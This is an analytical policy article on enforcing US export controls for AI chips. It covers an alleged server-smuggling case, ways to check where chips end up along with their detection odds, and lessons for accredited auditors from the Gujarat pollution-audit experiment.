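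Super Micro is not a defendant either, as it notes in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It says the men deceived it. It has cut ties with all three, appointed an acting chief compliance officer and opened an investigation led by independent directors. But the company had broken export-control rules before, in a case involving Iran, according to Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (2026). In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including two from Super Micro and one from Nvidia, over exports of AI servers to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026).

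Super Micro also says it had already banned dealings with Megaspeed, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026). Nvidia had a similar ban, which did not stop other sellers from supplying Megaspeed. The new indictment suggests that a banned customer can also evade a private ban by ordering under someone else's name. A front company can get around the Entity List too, but lying to do so can lead to prison.

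### Why BIS can't inspect everything

BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in the early 2020s. It completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products, from machine tools to aircraft parts. By comparison, the United Arab Emirates alone may buy up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, less than the value of the servers that allegedly went from Company-1 to China in a few weeks. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this budget would not fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its duties, and they also blame the agency's outdated technology.

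The number of sites matters more than the number of chips, because an inspector doesn't have to count every chip in a building. Comparing inspectors with chips therefore makes the task look harder than it is. Malaysia counts 117 data centers, including planned ones. Visiting each of them four times a year would take 468 checks, between a third and a half of what BIS used to do worldwide. BIS could probably manage that if it gave up much of its other work, but it would then have little time for the warehouses, resellers and small offices where chips are more likely to disappear.

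Avellar and Grunewald therefore want private firms to do much of the checking. Exporters could do it themselves, either voluntarily or as a condition of a license, or BIS could accredit independent auditors.

### Ways to check

The table lists the main options with Avellar and Grunewald's ratings. "High" means that state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms and professional smugglers would all find a method hard to evade. The ratings are based on the two researchers' judgment rather than test results.

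| Check | What happens | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | A checker traces a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | An inspector visits and compares serial numbers with the records | High | Replicas, and the cost of travel |
| Remote video inspection | Fixed cameras show the equipment to an inspector elsewhere | Medium | Fake video |
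| Directed video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them to go | Medium | Fake video, staged rooms |
| Random return | The owner must send back particular chips at short notice | High | Replicas, and the need for a complete registry |
| Audit of customer screening | An auditor checks whether the exporter investigated its buyers properly | Medium | Exporters that fail to report customers |
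| Audit of cloud capacity | An auditor checks how much compute each customer received | Medium | Customers that rent from several providers |

**On-site inspection.** After the Super Micro case, site visits merit their high rating only if inspectors do more than read stickers. Avellar and Grunewald want them to check that equipment works, look for signs of tampering on labels, and check the credentials of the people who show them around against a list submitted in advance. The best test is to power up a chip and have it prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key, which delay-based location checks also use. A plastic replica would fail this test. Because the test takes longer, inspectors could screen a site by serial number and test only a random sample of chips cryptographically.

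Inspectors also need to know what equipment should be on site, so BIS would have to require inventory logs from more companies, as it did from validated data centers.

**Video.** Video inspections save the cost of travel, but AI can now generate a convincing video of a data center that doesn't exist. Auditors could reduce this risk by controlling the video link and making unpredictable requests, such as asking an employee to open the third server in a rack or hold up a piece of paper with a code on it. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald suggest copying nuclear inspectors, who can combine cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around guarded material. A smuggler would then have to fool two independent systems at once.

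According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the 1990s partly because it relied on inspecting particular facilities. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake if they inspected every declared data center but never looked for undeclared ones.

BIS could check chips without sending inspectors by using random returns. It would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Data centers already replace faulty chips regularly, and BIS could lend them spares while the chips are away.

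This method would have made deception harder for Company-1. Its accomplices could prepare a warehouse for a visit on a known date, but they could not have known which of tens of thousands of chips they would have to produce. They might have sent a dummy with the right sticker, so the embassy would still need someone who can test a chip. Keeping the registry up to date would be the hard part, because BIS would need help from foreign resellers and governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want governments to track chip inventories, and compare AI chips to the uranium that states learned to guard.

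**Audits of customer screening.** Here the auditor examines the seller rather than the buyer. Exporters would collect information on the ownership, executives, intended use and facility addresses of high-risk customers, and screen it against government lists. They would then upload a report by an accredited auditor or screening service to a BIS website. BIS's software would compare the reports with the agency's shipping records and flag any large buyer without a report. In Company-1's case, a suspicious auditor could have called the owners of the data centers named in its leases.

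**Audits of cloud capacity.** Avellar and Grunewald wrote about these before November 2026, when the BIS rule on remote access gave them a clear legal purpose. The auditor estimates how much computing a customer has done:

**compute = peak speed × share of peak speed used × time × number of chips**

A customer that ran 1,000 H200s for 30 days at 40% of their top speed would have done about 10^24 calculations, or 1% of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. But under the new rule, a license depends on how much computing power a data center provides, not on the total work done. An auditor would have to find the largest number of chips that Chinese companies could use at any time, so logs showing which customer had which chips would be more useful than a monthly bill.

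To catch anyone who spreads rentals across several providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. That might work, but cloud companies compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to tell one another who those customers are.

### How many chips to check

Suppose that 5% of the chips in a data center are missing and an inspector tests 60 of the recorded chips, chosen at random. The chance that any one chip is present is 95%, so the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

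**1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%**

This is almost as true for 100,000 chips as for 2,000, which is why a small team can check a very large site.

Replicas change the result. If a replica stands in for each missing chip and fools the inspector four times in five, each test has only a 1% chance of finding a gap (5% × 20%). The chance of finding at least one in 60 tests falls to

**1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%**

The inspector would have to test about 300 chips to get back to 95%.

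This calculation assumes each replica has a separate chance of fooling the inspector. In practice, an inspector who only reads stickers may accept every good replica, while one who powers up the machines will accept none. If four in five inspectors only read stickers, the chance of detection is about 19% (20% × 95%). Checking more chips could raise it to at most 20%, so a better test would help more than a bigger sample.

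The sample also has to be spread across many servers. Chips usually come eight to a server, and smugglers steal servers whole. An inspector who opens eight servers and tests all 64 chips has made only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, the chance of detecting a missing one is about 34%.

None of this should have mattered at Company-1's warehouse. If nearly all the servers were dummies, as prosecutors allege, an inspector who plugged in one machine at random would almost certainly have discovered the fraud.

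The arithmetic also helps explain the appeal of private auditors. In the earlier example, the maximum civil fine would deter a reseller who could make 50% on a smuggled server only if the chance of detection was above one in six. If BIS visited one site in ten each year, that chance would be at most one in ten, even with perfect inspectors. Auditors who visited every site each year could exceed one in six with the 45% method, and just barely with the 19% one. Frequent inspections of middling quality may therefore deter smuggling better than excellent but rare ones. This optimistically assumes that BIS follows up each discovery and imposes the maximum fine.

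### Auditors accredited by BIS

No system for accrediting export auditors exists yet. Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald proposed one in March 2026 in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In Avellar and Grunewald's summary, BIS would accredit independent firms to carry out checks that it lacks the staff to do itself. Whether the system worked would depend largely on who chose the auditor, who paid and who was liable.

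The simplest arrangement is for BIS to publish a list of approved firms and let each exporter hire one. Avellar and Grunewald seem to propose this for audits of customer screening, since their steps have BIS keep a roster and the exporter submit the auditor's report. It would need little public money, and competition would keep fees down. But exporters would have a reason to look for the least thorough firm on the list. Chang allegedly found a "friendly" auditor for Company-1. G42 also chose and paid the firm that checked its removal of Chinese equipment.

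BIS could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund that every exporter pays into. A 0.1% charge on a $45,000 chip would raise $45, or $22.5 million for the 500,000 chips that the UAE may buy in a year. That would pay for many inspections while adding little to the price of each chip. BIS might need new authority from Congress to collect the money, and exporters would object to auditors they hadn't chosen.

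Under existing law, an auditing firm that knowingly signed a false report for BIS could already face civil and criminal penalties. A careless firm is harder to punish because it may honestly believe a report that it should have checked more thoroughly. Unless BIS wrote duties of care into the accreditation, the main threat to such a firm would be removal from the list of accredited auditors, which would still be a serious loss if it earned much of its income from this work.

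BIS would also have to decide how far a clean audit should protect the exporter. With complete protection, careless companies would see the auditor's fee as cheap insurance against penalties, but with none, companies would have less reason to cooperate. A sensible compromise would be to reduce the penalty for an exporter that passed an honest audit, as BIS already does for companies with good compliance programs, but to give no credit to one that hid something from the auditor.

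### The Gujarat experiment

Good evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high potential to pollute must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

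They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Factories in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random share of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

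The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors in the control group reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was complying. The factories they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

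Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from changed incentives rather than from selecting more honest auditors.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It is stronger evidence for the full set of changes than for the claim that auditors become honest once the company stops paying them. A system that assigned chip auditors at random but never repeated their inspections might achieve much less.

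### What would carry over to chips

The conflict of interest is much the same. An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to provide what the client wants, whether that is a reading below the limit for a factory or a report that lets a chip exporter's next shipment go. BIS could copy the Gujarat system fairly directly for counting chips, because a second inspector can return to the same data center a week later and check the same serial numbers.

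It would be much harder to repeat an audit of who the customers are. Technicians in Gujarat could measure a factory's smoke again to learn whether the auditor had lied, but no instrument can measure who ultimately controls a company in Singapore. If two auditors disagree about whether its real owner is in Hangzhou, BIS may not be able to tell which one is right, so it couldn't easily reward accuracy. It could test auditors on shell companies it had set up itself, but smugglers would probably hide their ownership better than BIS did.

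In Gujarat, the main problem was that auditors knowingly misreported what they found. Company-1 allegedly tried to deceive the auditors as well. Paying auditors differently would have helped with the "friendly" one, but an honest auditor who didn't switch on the servers could still have been fooled by a warehouse full of Super Micro boxes. Chip auditors need technical training as well as independence, and few firms have experience with AI data centers. Some of those that do also advise chipmakers or cloud companies. Some of Alvarez & Marsal's consultants, for example, once advised G42. If BIS excluded every firm with such ties, it might have too few left to assign auditors at random.

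Another difference is that Gujarat's regulator had legal power over every factory in the experiment, whereas BIS would be sending auditors into buildings in other countries. A company that wants more American chips can agree to let auditors in, but its government can overrule it, as China did when it refused inspections of American supercomputers in the 1990s. Local auditors may get in more easily than American officials, but they would also be easier for a local government to pressure, especially where the data center belongs to the state or to a member of the ruling family.

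Finally, Gujarat's factories had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could shut them down. Chip buyers would have less to fear if the Commerce Department failed to act on auditors' reports, just as it has allegedly let smuggling cases lapse. More auditors would also mean more reports for its staff to read.
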